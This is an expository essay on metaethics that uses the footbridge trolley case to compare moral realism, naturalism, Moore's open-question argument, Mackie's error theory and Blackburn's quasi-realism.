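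The word "all" excludes some views that look realist at first. Suppose a woman has a reason to apologise if and only if she would think so in reflective equilibrium, the state in which all her evaluative judgments cohere with one another. She may then have a reason to apologise without realising it, so her reason does not depend on what she now thinks about apologising. Street still calls this view anti-realist because the reason depends on her attitudes taken together. A realist in Street's sense thinks that someone could reflect as carefully as possible, reach a perfectly coherent set of values, and still be wrong.

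As in the footbridge case, this allows mental facts to affect moral ones. Hitler's moral depravity depended on his attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights instead of dictatorship and genocide. But given those attitudes, the realist thinks he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thinks about it. Street borrows the term "stance-independence" for this from the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau.

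The best reason to prefer the stronger definition is that it separates two groups who disagree about something important. One group thinks that slavery is wrong because of the attitudes people have, or would have after reflection. The other thinks that people should disapprove of slavery because it is wrong. W. D. Ross, in the second group, called the idea that our admiration makes an action good "a strange reversal of the natural order of thought". He thought that people admire an action for a goodness it would have even if nobody admired it.

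Some arguments also apply to only one of the groups. According to Street, natural selection has had a huge influence on what people value. Most people think they have stronger obligations to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors who were inclined that way left more descendants. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to them, unless it favoured ancestors who could detect them. Street thinks a better explanation is that these judgments helped people to reproduce, whether or not they were true. If moral truths depend on what people value, there is no coincidence to explain. Realists have replied that the coincidence is less remarkable if cooperation and social bonds are independently valuable, since evolution would have encouraged them anyway.

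It is hard to say exactly which kinds of dependence disqualify a theory. Classic utilitarianism makes rightness depend on happiness, which is a state of mind. Joyce's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Elizabeth Tropman (2018), on which a moral fact about an act fails to be objective only if it depends solely on some actual or imaginary person's attitudes to the act or opinion of its moral status. Utilitarianism passes this test because, on that theory, whether to push the man depends partly on what else the bystander could do and how much happiness would result.

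Gideon Rosen doubts that any such line marks a real difference. Suppose that a law is constitutional if and only if the Supreme Court would judge it constitutional after investigating. Facts about how judges would rule seem as objective as the fact that a mouse would run from a cat. If constitutionality consists in such facts, Rosen asks, why should it be less objective than they are? Dunaway replies that this step is a substantial assumption. Even if it is an objective fact that constitutionality depends on what judges would think, constitutionality itself may not be objective.

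### Six theories under two definitions

Suppose the deontologist on the footbridge says "Pushing the man is wrong", and her sentence is true. The table gives six accounts of what makes it true.

| Theory | What makes the sentence true | Realist on the minimal definition? | Realist on the stronger definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Subjectivism | The speaker disapproves of pushing him | Yes, if this is what the sentence means | No |
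| Cultural relativism | The conventions of the speaker's society forbid it | Yes, if this is what the sentence means | No |
| Ideal-observer theory | A perfectly informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it | Yes | Usually no, but disputed |
| Divine command theory | God forbids it | Yes | Depends on whether God's attitudes count |
| Kantian constructivism | Rational agents could not consistently will a principle that allows it | Yes | No |
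| Parfit's view | No part of reality; it is true as arithmetic is true | Yes | Yes |

Classifying subjectivism as realist will surprise many philosophers, since Dunaway observes that most would readily call it anti-realist. Sayre-McCord agrees that it usually is, but he thinks the trouble lies in the subjectivist's account of meaning. Two people with very different desires can agree that something is good, and each can express this by saying "It is good". If "good" meant "good for me", they would be talking about different things. So moral sentences probably do not mean what Simple Subjectivists say, and the truth of "I disapprove of pushing him" does not show that "Pushing him is wrong" is true. Sayre-McCord thinks it is more charitable to read such a theory as a proposal to replace moral language, which would appeal mainly to people who already think that ordinary moral claims are not true.

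Cultural relativism has a similar problem. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict called morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits". If she was right, someone in a society that approved of shoving strangers off bridges could not intelligibly object to the custom on moral grounds, and sociologists could settle moral questions by finding out what people approve of. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, therefore gives relativism two classifications. Relativists are realists if they think that moral judgments have been about relative facts all along. They are anti-realists if they think that ordinary moral judgments are untrue and offer relative facts as a substitute. (Joyce's imaginary believer in castes, who thinks that the universe itself gives different people different duties, is a realist on both definitions.)

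In 1952 Roderick Firth defended an ideal-observer theory, which he called objectivist. On this theory, an act is wrong if an all-knowing, disinterested and dispassionate observer would disapprove of it. No such observer has to exist, so nobody's actual attitudes make the act wrong. Joyce nevertheless classes the theory as non-objectivist, because the verdict still depends on how some mind would respond. He adds that the theory has trouble explaining why anyone should care about the observer's disapproval. Perhaps Firth's observer would disapprove of stealing a newspaper and drunken Vikings would cheer it, but calling one of these facts "wrongness" does not make it matter. Replacing the observer with an idealised version of the person acting makes it easier to see why she should care, but then the same act may be right for her and wrong for someone else.

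Whether divine command theory counts as realist under the stronger definition depends on how that definition is worded. Sayre-McCord's description of mind-dependence includes God's mind, so a divine command theorist thinks that moral truths are mind-dependent. Street's definition mentions only "our" attitudes, and God's commands do not depend on those, so a divine command theorist might be a realist in her sense. Classifying the theory as realist under the minimal definition assumes that there is a God who forbids things. An atheist who thinks that "wrong" means "forbidden by God" is an error theorist.

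Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think moral requirements come from the standpoint of a rational agent. They can say that the bystander must not push even if he wants to, because no change in his desires would release him from what reason demands. This is much closer to ordinary ideas of moral authority than Benedict's view, but the requirement still comes from agents, not from anything independent of them. Shafer-Landau, Derek Parfit and others think this replaces the original question with a different one. However, Sayre-McCord's entry on realism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions self-described realists who regard some versions of constructivism as serious candidates for defending realism.

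Parfit is a realist on both definitions, but he refused the name. In *On What Matters*, he held that there are irreducibly normative truths, for example about what we have reason to do, and that they do not depend on anyone's desires or opinions. He came to call this view non-realist cognitivism because he thought that normative truths do not describe, or correspond to, any part of reality. His model was mathematics, where a mathematician can truly say that there are infinitely many prime numbers without believing in a realm where the numbers exist.

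A third definition helps explain why Parfit refused to call himself a realist. Dunaway quotes Ralph Wedgwood, who thinks that a realist about the normative must hold that some normative facts are "part of reality itself". Parfit denied this. But if being part of reality means being fundamental, or not holding in virtue of anything else, then the definition also excludes everyone who identifies moral facts with psychological or social ones. It is also hard to be sure what Parfit was denying, because a truth that holds whatever anyone thinks, and that people can discover or miss, already has most of what other realists want from a moral reality.

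Two writers can agree about a theory and disagree about its label. In his 1986 paper "Moral Realism," Peter Railton held that a person's own good is, roughly, what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If Ann, fully informed, would want herself to want a long life, then a long life is part of her good, but it would stop being so if her attitudes changed enough. Sayre-McCord lists proposals of this kind among the naturalist versions of realism, while Street classes Railton's as anti-realist, though the two could agree about everything that is good for Ann and why. Crispin Wright said that a philosopher who announces that she is a realist about ethics has probably conveyed very little.

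### Moore's open-question argument

Realists also divide into naturalists, who think moral facts are of the kind the sciences study, and non-naturalists, who disagree. Natural properties are hard to define precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes one option, which is to count a claim as natural if it contains no normative words such as "good" and "wrong".

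Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the most famous argument against naturalism. Suppose that someone defines "good" as "pleasant". Moore's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. If "good" meant the same as "pleasant", nobody who understood both words could sensibly wonder whether a pleasant thing was good.
2. People who understand both words can sensibly wonder this.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as "pleasant".
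4. The same is true of any other natural term that someone might propose instead of "pleasant".
5. If goodness were a natural property, "good" would mean the same as some natural term.
6. So goodness is not a natural property.

The first premise relies on a contrast between "good" and words such as "triangle". Someone who says that a shape is a triangle and then wonders whether it has three sides does not understand the word "triangle". But someone who knows that a bully enjoys tormenting people can wonder whether his pleasure is good without misunderstanding anything. Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property that we cannot analyse or perceive with the senses. He did not think that "good" is meaningless, since he thought that everyone understands the question "Is this good?" Non-cognitivists accepted his case against definitions but thought that he had missed the possibility that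 calling a thing good does not describe it at all.

Several of the premises are open to dispute. Moore could not test every natural term, and the failure of a few proposals is only weak evidence that they will all fail. Some correct definitions are also not obvious to people who understand the words. Frank Jackson, for example, thinks a correct analysis of moral terms might be so complex that competent speakers would fail to recognise it. Moore considered the more complicated proposal that to be good is to be what we desire to desire, and rejected it on the same grounds as "pleasant". According to Pigden's *Desiring to Desire*, David Lewis introduced his own theory of value in 1989 by joking that he was the person Moore had warned people against.

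### Water and H2O

The most influential reply rejects the fifth premise, which assumes that two words can name the same property only if they have the same meaning. Water is H2O, but people used the word "water" competently for thousands of years without knowing this. Even now, someone who understands both terms can know that her glass contains water and sensibly ask whether it contains H2O. If an open question showed that two properties were different, this one would show that water is not H2O.

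Chemists discovered that water is H2O by investigating water, and could not have found it by thinking about what the word means. Philosophers call "Water is H2O" a synthetic definition, as opposed to an analytic one such as "A triangle has three sides". Geirsson explains in *Moral Twin Earth* that if moral terms have synthetic definitions too, realists have a fairly straightforward answer to Moore. Goodness might be the same property as, say, satisfying human needs, even though the concepts differ and whether they pick out the same property remains an open question to anyone who has only the concepts.

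This reply shows only that Moore's argument does not rule out naturalism. It does not show that any particular identity is true or that moral words work the way "water" does.

### Cornell realism

In the 1980s Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon argued that moral words work in roughly this way. Other philosophers called their position Cornell realism, because most of its main defenders had studied or worked at Cornell University. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, describe it as three claims. The first is that moral terms name moral properties. The second is that these properties are identical to, or at least depend on, properties that we can describe without moral words and that play a causal and explanatory role. The third is that these descriptive properties causally regulate our use of moral terms.

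The last claim comes from a theory of reference developed by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. People began to use a word for the liquid in wells and rivers, and later speakers picked up the word, intending to refer to the same thing. Because of this chain, "water" referred to H2O long before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Boyd thinks "good" and "right" also refer to whatever properties have regulated their use, even if speakers have false beliefs about those properties. He thinks goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, tend to occur together, and support one another.

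Cornell realists also think that moral properties help to explain events. Sturgeon argued that Hitler's depravity explains some of what he did, since he would not have done it if he had not been depraved. This responds to critics who say we have no reason to believe in moral facts because they explain nothing. The critics can reply that a full psychological description of Hitler would explain his actions just as well without the word "depraved". But if his depravity is identical to some of the facts in that description, the two explanations do not compete, just as an explanation that mentions water does not compete with one that mentions H2O.

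Sturgeon and Brink think that we find out which natural property is rightness by constructing the best moral theory we can, not by studying the word "right". On their view, we start from judgments that we are confident about and adjust them to fit with one another and with science. The best theory might identify rightness with producing the most happiness, in which case the consequentialist on the footbridge would be right, other things being equal. Or it might identify rightness with always treating people as ends and never merely as means, which would favour the deontologist. Cornell realists can therefore agree about what moral facts are in general but disagree about whether to push.

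Whether they are realists in the stronger sense depends on what fixes the reference of moral words. Suppose that "good" refers to one property because of our attitudes, and would have referred to another if our attitudes had been different. Then people with those other attitudes would not be making a mistake when they used "good" for the other property. Street therefore excludes such views from realism, even if their defenders add that "good" always refers to the property that our actual attitudes pick out. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons use a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to argue that Boyd's theory has this sort of consequence.

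Brink later changed the account, partly to avoid that difficulty. On his version, moral terms refer to whatever properties people need to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another. Brogaard and Slote object that this commits him to a form of anti-realism about truth. They favour a naturalism that does not rely on scientific discovery. On their view, an act is wrong when it shows that the agent lacks empathy. Whether someone lacks empathy is a natural fact about her, but they think we can work out a priori what counts as lacking it.

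### The price of non-naturalism

Non-naturalists, including Moore, Shafer-Landau, David Enoch and T. M. Scanlon, think that no discovery about the natural world could be a discovery of what goodness is. The gap that Ayer relied on gives their view some support, since the bystander may know everything that will happen if he pushes the man and still not know whether he ought to. But the gap is not unique to morality. Sayre-McCord points out in his encyclopedia entry that claims that leave out psychology never logically entail a psychological conclusion, and nobody thinks this makes it impossible to justify claims about psychology.

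Non-naturalists' main difficulty is explaining how moral properties are connected to natural ones. If two acts are exactly alike in every natural respect, it seems impossible that only one of them is wrong. Philosophers say that moral properties supervene on natural ones. Naturalists who think wrongness is a natural property can explain this simply, since two acts with all the same natural properties cannot differ in wrongness. Moore accepted supervenience, but Brogaard and Slote say that non-naturalists have to treat it as a brute fact, with no further explanation.

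Non-naturalists must also explain how we could know about properties that we cannot perceive and that, on most versions of the view, cause nothing. Moore appealed to intuition. Scanlon and others compare ethics to mathematics, where people seem to gain knowledge by careful thought, without observing numbers or being affected by them.

Parfit denies that moral truths describe any part of reality, so he does not have to say what moral properties are made of or where they are. This makes the comparison with mathematics easier to accept. But he still has to explain supervenience. If pushing the man is wrong, then pushing another man in exactly the same circumstances is wrong too, and this needs an explanation whether or not wrongness is part of reality.

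## Error theory and what it leaves of normative ethics

Error theorists often agree with non-naturalists about what a moral fact would have to be like, but conclude that there are none. They combine a claim about language, that anyone who says pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong attributes a certain kind of property to the push, with a claim about the world, that nothing has properties of that kind. A philosopher can accept one claim and reject the other. Enoch agrees that moral talk is about irreducibly moral facts, but he thinks they exist. A Cornell realist can agree that no such facts exist but deny that moral talk needs them.

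Error theorists describe what is missing in different ways. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, mention objective prescriptions, irreducible normativity and categorical reasons for action. The phrase "objectively prescriptive" comes from J. L. Mackie, who introduced the term "error theory" in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains which requirements Mackie rejected. "Go to bed now" usually carries an unspoken condition, such as "if you want a decent night's sleep", and a speaker should withdraw it if the listener doesn't care about sleep. Nobody withdraws "Don't murder children" on learning that the listener enjoys murdering children. It is a categorical imperative, meaning one that applies to people whatever they want. Mackie accepted some categorical imperatives. He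 thought a stranger's agony gives me a reason to help even if I have no desire to, but only because of an institution, a set of human practices with rules, like chess or promising. He rejected requirements that depend on no institution and "simply are there, in the nature of things".

### Relativity and queerness

Mackie's argument from relativity starts from moral disagreement:

1. Moral views vary enormously, and moral disagreements are unusually hard to settle.
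2. The best explanation is that people's moral judgments reflect the ways of life they take part in, not that some people have better access than others to objective moral facts.
3. So there are probably no objective moral facts.

Mackie used monogamy as an example of moral disagreement between cultures. It seems unlikely that one culture could detect the moral facts about marriage and another could not. More probably, monogamy developed in only one of them, and moral approval followed.

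The usual objection is that much of this disagreement is shallow. Two societies might agree that a marriage should provide for children and differ only about which arrangement does so. This objection works less well for normative theories, because the deontologist and the consequentialist agree about what will happen if the man falls and still disagree about a fundamental principle. A realist can also say that beliefs about medicine have reflected people's ways of life, yet there are facts about what cures malaria. But in medicine, more evidence tends to end disagreement.

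In 1946 Mackie thought that relativity was his stronger argument. By 1977 he preferred the argument from queerness, as Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, points out. Applied to the footbridge, the usual version goes like this:

1. If pushing the man is wrong, then something objectively prescriptive exists.
2. Nothing objectively prescriptive exists.
3. So pushing the man is not wrong.

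Mackie defended the second premise by saying that objective prescriptions would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. The objection about the faculty depends on the one about the prescriptions, since only strange properties would require a special faculty.

Mackie does not make entirely clear what is supposed to be strange about objective values. One of his illustrations was Plato's Form of the Good, which moves anyone who recognises it. Another was the eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke's idea that a situation could in itself demand a certain act. A depressed man who knows he ought to visit his mother but feels no urge to go is a problem only for Plato's idea, since he may have a reason to go even though nothing moves him. So the argument is more convincing if it is about reasons rather than motives.

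Naturalists reject the first premise. If "wrong" works like "water", it may refer to some natural property even though most speakers falsely believe that wrongness contains a demand. Error theorists answer that the demand is too central to give up. They say that if a person could escape a requirement by not caring about it, it would not be a moral requirement. So the dispute is partly over whether "wrong" refers to something despite speakers' false beliefs, as "water" does, or refers to nothing, as "phlogiston" does.

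### Companions in guilt

Non-naturalists accept the first premise and attack the second. Suppose the bystander sees the trolley coming. He has a reason to believe that it is coming, even if he would much rather believe that it isn't. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) puts the reply in this form:

1. Reasons for belief are categorical.
2. There are reasons for belief.
3. So something categorical exists.

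Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument because moral reasons share their supposed fault with reasons for belief, which few people are willing to give up. An error theorist who denies that there are reasons for belief must also deny that anyone has a reason to believe error theory.

Cowie gave one of the error theorists' three replies in 2014. He accepted that reasons for belief are categorical and strange, but argued that we have to believe in them anyway because denying them is self-defeating, whereas denying moral reasons is not. He compared this to mathematics, where some philosophers who dislike abstract objects accept numbers because science cannot do without them. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* answers with the example of Alice, who disbelieves in ghosts and ghouls because "spooky things do not exist". If science forces her to accept ghosts, she can no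 longer reject ghouls on that ground. She might still say that nobody needs ghouls, but this argument is weaker than Mackie's, which was that objective prescriptions are too strange to exist.

Jonas Olson denies that reasons for belief are categorical. He first suggested that they depend on people's goals or roles, and later that they come from the function of belief, so that believing against the evidence is a kind of malfunction. Critics of the earlier view object that even reasons that depend on goals involve something categorical. If you want to pass tomorrow's logic exam, you have a reason to read the logic book tonight, however much you would like to watch television. Your goal *favours* reading, and none of your desires can change that. Olson's defenders can reply that "favours" only means that reading is likely to help you pass. Their critics think that, on this account, nobody could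 be irrational.

Bart Streumer accepts the conclusion that Cowie and Olson try to avoid. He thinks there are no reasons of any kind and that nobody can believe this, which would explain why the view seems incredible.

*No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) defends one reply to the companions-in-guilt argument by arguing that objections to the reply will not persuade people who already disbelieve in categorical normativity. That is probably true, but the companions-in-guilt argument is still useful against someone who rejects moral reasons but takes reasons for belief for granted.

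### If pushing is not wrong, is it permissible?

Suppose that the argument from queerness succeeds. The consequentialist on the footbridge might be pleased to hear that the push is not wrong, since it seems to follow that he may push. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, discuss a puzzle of this kind about lying. Here is the same puzzle about the footbridge, with "wrong" meaning "impermissible":

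1. "Pushing is wrong" is false.
2. So pushing is not wrong.
3. Every act is either wrong or permissible.
4. So pushing is permissible.

The same reasoning applies to every act, so everything is permissible. But "Everything is permissible" looks like a moral claim, and error theorists say no moral claim is true. If they therefore call "Pushing is permissible" false, it follows that pushing is not permissible, and so is wrong. Ronald Dworkin, who thought scepticism about morality was itself a moral position, was among those who took this as a reason to reject error theory.

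Streumer and Wodak deny that every act is either wrong or permissible. Imagine a community whose members think that every house is either spiritually pure or spiritually impure. When a sceptic tells them that a certain house is not impure, they conclude that she thinks it is pure, but she doesn't believe in spiritual purity. Similarly, a stone is neither mortal nor immortal. Streumer and Wodak conclude that "Every act is either wrong or permissible" is a general moral claim, not a rule of logic. People hear "Lying is not wrong" as "Lying is permissible" because they assume that the speaker accepts this general claim, and an error theorist can tell them that she doesn't.

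Error theory's claim that no act is obligatory or permissible conflicts with the best-developed account of what "ought" and "may" mean, which comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. On her account, a moral standard ranks the possible situations open to people. An act is obligatory if it happens in all of the best ones and permissible if it happens in at least one. Tiefensee, in *‘Ought’ and Error*, asks what follows if there is no moral standard. If all the situations tie for best, then pushing happens in at least one of the best ones, because the bystander could push, and "Pushing is permissible" is true. If no situation is best, then pushing trivially happens in all of the best ones, because there aren't any, and "Pushing is obligatory" is true.

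Error theorists can reject Kratzer's account, but they then need another. Tiefensee and Wheeler, in *Why formal objections to the error theory are sound*, argue that theories of meaning usually distinguish two words by finding conditions in which one applies and the other does not, so someone who thinks that "obligatory" and "permissible" never apply must distinguish them in some other way. Tiefensee and Wheeler also reject the appeal to purity, since a theory can seem consistent when it isn't. Frege, for example, accepted a principle about sets until Russell derived a contradiction from it. Streumer and Wodak (2023), in *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?*, reply that the principles behind the puzzle are much more contentious than people assume. It is very hard to believe that the sceptic about purity contradicts herself, so the fault probably lies in the theory of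 meaning, but nobody has shown exactly where.

Error theorists can also say that moral sentences presuppose objective prescriptions. "Jill stopped falling" and "Jill didn't stop falling" both presuppose that Jill was falling, and if she was never falling, both speakers have made the same mistake. Perl and Schroeder (2017), in *Attributing Error Without Taking a Stand*, recommend this view to error theorists who want to stay out of first-order disputes. The deontologist who says that pushing is wrong and the consequentialist who says that it isn't would then be equally mistaken.

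Olson tries to stay out of such disputes in a simpler way, by holding that "Pushing is wrong" is a moral claim but "Pushing is not wrong" is not. Perl and Schroeder object that a question and its possible answers belong to the same subject. If the claim that dinosaurs had feathers belongs to palaeontology, so does the claim that they did not.

But the appeal to presupposition has its own difficulties. Its defenders usually have to say that some sentences are neither true nor false, and they need to explain how an error theorist can say "Nothing is wrong" without making the mistake herself. Perl and Schroeder point out that presuppositions sometimes lapse. On a dry day, someone can sensibly say that the rain never stopped because there was no rain, although "stopped" normally presupposes that there was some. Streumer and Wodak doubt the comparison with Jill. Nobody has supernatural powers,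 so "Barack Obama has supernatural powers" seems simply false and its denial true.

*Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory* (Hamer 2026) instead distinguishes two senses of "permissible". When people say that killing in self-defence is permissible, they mean that something justifies an act that would normally be wrong. When they say that pouring some coffee is permissible, they mean only that nothing forbids it. An error theorist can accept that everything is permissible in this weak sense. Hamer compares it to the godlessness of the universe, which is the absence of a supernatural property. Every act is also weakly impermissible, because nothing justifies it. The drawback is that "Torture is permissible" sounds like much more than a report that there are no moral reasons. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* defends the opposite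 view, that calling any act permissible entails that there is a moral law.

| Way out | "Pushing is wrong" | "Pushing is not wrong" | "Pushing is permissible" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not wrong does not imply permissible | False | True | False | A new account of what "ought" and "may" mean |
| Moral sentences have a false presupposition | Untrue | Untrue | Untrue | Usually, some sentences are neither true nor false |
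| "Permissible" has a weak sense | False | True | True in the weak sense only | Everything is permissible, in words that mislead |

Only the appeal to presupposition keeps error theorists out of the dispute about pushing someone off the bridge. On the other two views, "Pushing is not wrong" is true, so the deontologist, who thinks pushing is wrong, and the consequentialist, who thinks the bystander must push, are both mistaken. Moral convictions can therefore be evidence against error theory. Most people are more confident that it is wrong to inflict pain for no reason than they are of any premise about queerness. If error theory implies that it isn't wrong, they can count their confidence against the theory, as they would against a normative theory with the same implication.

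### What to do with consequentialism and deontology

If error theory is true, neither consequentialism nor deontology is. People would still have to decide whether to keep talking about right and wrong. Abolitionists such as Richard Garner and Ian Hinckfuss think we should stop. Garner wants to avoid the error, while Hinckfuss argued that moral talk generally does harm. For an abolitionist, choosing between consequentialism and deontology is like choosing between two theories of phlogiston. The bystander in a trolley case still has to decide what to do, but he can only ask how much he cares about the five workmen and whether he could bear to push someone.

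The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism* quotes Crispin Wright's objection that Mackie's error theory "simply relegates moral discourse to bad faith". Wright thought that a person who has learned that moral claims cannot be true should give up making them.

Olson, a conservationist, thinks that moral beliefs are worth keeping although they are untrue, and that people can believe error theory in the seminar room and moral claims everywhere else. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, calls such contradictory beliefs "epistemologically unhealthy and weird". Conservationism also makes ordinary moral judgments easier to keep than normative theories. A mother can forget about error theory while she teaches her son not to lie, but people mostly compare consequentialism with deontology in seminar rooms, where, on Olson's proposal, they believe error theory.

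Fictionalists, including Joyce, want to replace moral belief with something like make-believe. They must then choose which story to tell. A story in which people have rights might restrain someone tempted to harm others for a good cause, even if a story about outcomes would sometimes save more lives. But a person may not give up much for a story she knows she is making up. Mackie similarly doubted that anyone could consistently "make a big thing of praising" a god who existed only in people's minds.

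Other error theorists would keep the words and change what they mean. Sebastian Köhler and Ridge have discussed "revolutionary expressivism", the view that we should start using moral sentences to express attitudes, as expressivists think we already do. The deontologist and the consequentialist could then continue their argument as a disagreement in attitude. The standard worry is that this changes the subject. McPherson and Plunkett answer that a reformed concept can sometimes keep its topic, as the concept of mass arguably did when physicists moved from Newton's theory to general relativity.

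### Which concepts to use

McPherson and Plunkett think that proposals to abandon, keep or reform moral thought and talk answer a normative question, so they are not rival metaethical theories. Metaethics, as they define it, describes the moral thought and talk that people actually have. They assign the normative question to conceptual ethics, the study of which words and concepts we ought to use. The two fields need different evidence. Linguistics and psychology can help to show what "wrong" means, but they don't settle what it ought to mean.

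McPherson and Plunkett then extend this to views other than error theory. Suppose that Simple Subjectivism is true, so that "Pushing is wrong" means "I disapprove of pushing". The two people on the bridge are then not contradicting each other, and philosophers usually treat this as a reason to reject subjectivism. But perhaps subjectivism is true of the words we have, and we should regret that and change them. McPherson and Plunkett treat Korsgaard's case against realism in the same way. She argues that facts independent of an agent's own point of view could not show him why he should do what morality requires when it is hard. If she is right, our moral concepts may still be realist ones, but in that case we ought to deliberate with different concepts.

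Two philosophers who both call themselves constructivists may disagree about what moral words now mean, if one is describing their current meaning and the other is proposing a new one. This complicates the use of metaethical labels.

We need a standard to decide which concepts we *ought* to use, and an arbitrary set of rules will not do. McPherson and Plunkett think the standard should be authoritative, meaning that it captures what really matters. An error theorist about morality alone can accept this, perhaps by appealing to people's interests. Streumer cannot, because he thinks that nothing is authoritative. He also cannot solve the problem by inventing a new concept, just as chemists did not bring phlogiston into existence by giving the word a meaning.

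Someone in Streumer's position could go on using authoritative concepts while believing that nothing satisfies them, or could accept that there are many standards and none is authoritative. In the second case, the best that anyone could say for a standard might be that it is the one to use, judged by its own criteria. McPherson and Plunkett find both options bleak, but that does not make either inconsistent. Someone who only wants to know which concepts would serve what they care about can still find out.

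### How Mackie could write normative ethics

Mackie seems to have thought that this was enough. After attacking objective values in his first chapter, he defended a normative theory with both consequentialist and deontological parts. Gilbert Harman joked that it was almost as if Mackie had shown that God does not exist and then considered "whether He is wise and loving".

Mackie held that morality is "not to be discovered but to be made". He thought it was misleading to ask the usual question of whether we should always bring about the best results or whether some things must not be done whatever the results, because it asks for an objective prescription. He asked instead what guides to conduct *we want people to adopt*. These might all tell people to bring about something as far as possible, or some might simply forbid certain kinds of acts. In the footbridge case, this means asking whether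 we want people to be unwilling to push strangers off bridges, even to save more lives. Someone could want this because she distrusts the calculations people make in an emergency, without believing that the man's rights are part of the nature of things.

Scholars disagree about how this fits with the first chapter. Joyce reads Mackie as a fictionalist because Mackie mentions a "useful fiction" on the book's last page. But Berker and Ridge point out that this fiction is the *objectification* of moral values, not morality itself. Olson reads Mackie as a conservationist, which fits badly with Mackie's remark, in a book published a year earlier, that ethics needed conceptual reform.

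Berker argues that Mackie was not an error theorist in the modern sense. By Berker's count, Mackie's first chapter denies that there are objective values forty-six times and never denies that there are moral values. Mackie also called his view "moral subjectivism", which would be a strange name for the view that nothing is right or wrong, and later described it as a reply to nihilism about value. Some evidence counts against Berker's reading. Mackie called himself a moral sceptic, which Berker admits is puzzling, and he raised the possibility that all affirmative moral judgments are false but never directly said whether they are.

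Ridge, developing a proposal by Victor Moberger, compares Mackie's project to pruning the senses of a word. People sometimes use "lucky" for a quality that makes a gambler likely to win his next bet, and nobody has that quality. But they also use it for someone who has done better than anyone could have expected, and many people are lucky in that sense. On this reading, Mackie thought that moral words have one sense that involves a claim to objectivity and another that doesn't, and that we should keep only the second.

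If Berker or Ridge is right, Mackie could consistently say that pushing the man is wrong. His case against objective values would then support error theory only if moral values must be objective to exist, which he may never have believed.

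## Quasi-realism and the difficulty of telling it from realism

Mackie denied that there are objective values but went on making moral judgments, and expressivists are in a similar position. They think the deontologist on the footbridge expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, when she says pushing the man is wrong. But she will probably also say it is true that pushing him is wrong, that she could be mistaken, and that it would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Ayer could not accept the first of these claims, but Blackburn and Gibbard want to show that she is entitled to all three. Blackburn calls this programme quasi-realism. It aims to explain, starting only from attitudes, why people are entitled to speak of moral truth, fact and knowledge.

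### From disapproval to truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two routes Blackburn has taken to moral truth, a slow track and a fast track. On the slow track, he goes through the features of moral talk that seem to require moral facts, such as conditionals and the possibility of error, and tries to show that each makes sense as a way of managing attitudes. His treatment of the Frege-Geach problem is part of this track. On the fast track, he adopts minimalism about truth, the view that calling a sentence true says no more than the sentence itself. "It is true that the trolley is moving" adds nothing to "The trolley is moving", and "It is true that pushing him is wrong" likewise adds nothing to "Pushing him is wrong". If the shorter sentence expresses disapproval, so does the longer one.

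Paul Horwich's version of minimalism is the best known. Simpson (2020), in *Creeping Minimalism and Subject Matter*, sets it out with the schema "the proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*". Horwich thinks that anyone who accepts instances of the schema, such as "the proposition that grass is green is true if and only if grass is green", understands truth completely. He denies that true propositions share any further property, such as the relation to the world that correspondence theorists think makes them true. He also thinks that the proposition about grass is true *because* grass is green. Truth itself therefore explains nothing, since we could explain anything we might explain by the proposition's truth just as well by the colour of the grass.

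Blackburn, in *An Ethical Dialogue*, imagines a conversation between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist. When the realist asks where truth comes in, the quasi-realist asks for an example of a moral issue, and they consider whether people must give part of their income to charity. If we decide that we must, we think that is the truth, and "there is no further question of truth". The quasi-realist gives a similar answer to the charge of relativism. If I think that people ought to give a tenth of their income and you think they need not, I think you are wrong, and someone who says that each of us has his own truth has only avoided deciding about charity.

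### Wrong whatever anyone thought

It seems harder for an expressivist to say that pushing the man would be wrong whatever anyone thought. If moral judgments express our attitudes, then surely wrongness depends on our attitudes, and pushing people off bridges would become permissible if we all came to like it. Blackburn denies this, and Gibbard follows the same strategy. Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, divides it into four steps, which go as follows for the footbridge:

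1. "Pushing him is wrong because we disapprove of it" means the same as "If we didn't disapprove of pushing him, it wouldn't be wrong."
2. This conditional, like other moral sentences, expresses an attitude.
3. So does its denial, "Even if we didn't disapprove of pushing him, it would still be wrong."
4. A quasi-realist can reject the attitude that the conditional expresses and accept the one that its denial expresses.

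Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, describes the attitude in the third step as disapproval of doing an act in circumstances where we do not disapprove of it. Suppose that a drug stopped everyone disapproving of pushing strangers off bridges. The deontologist can now disapprove of pushing people in that situation, although she would not disapprove if she had taken the drug. Gibbard's theory allows the same move with plans. A person can plan not to drive home drunk, and her plan can cover an evening when being drunk makes her believe that she drives well.

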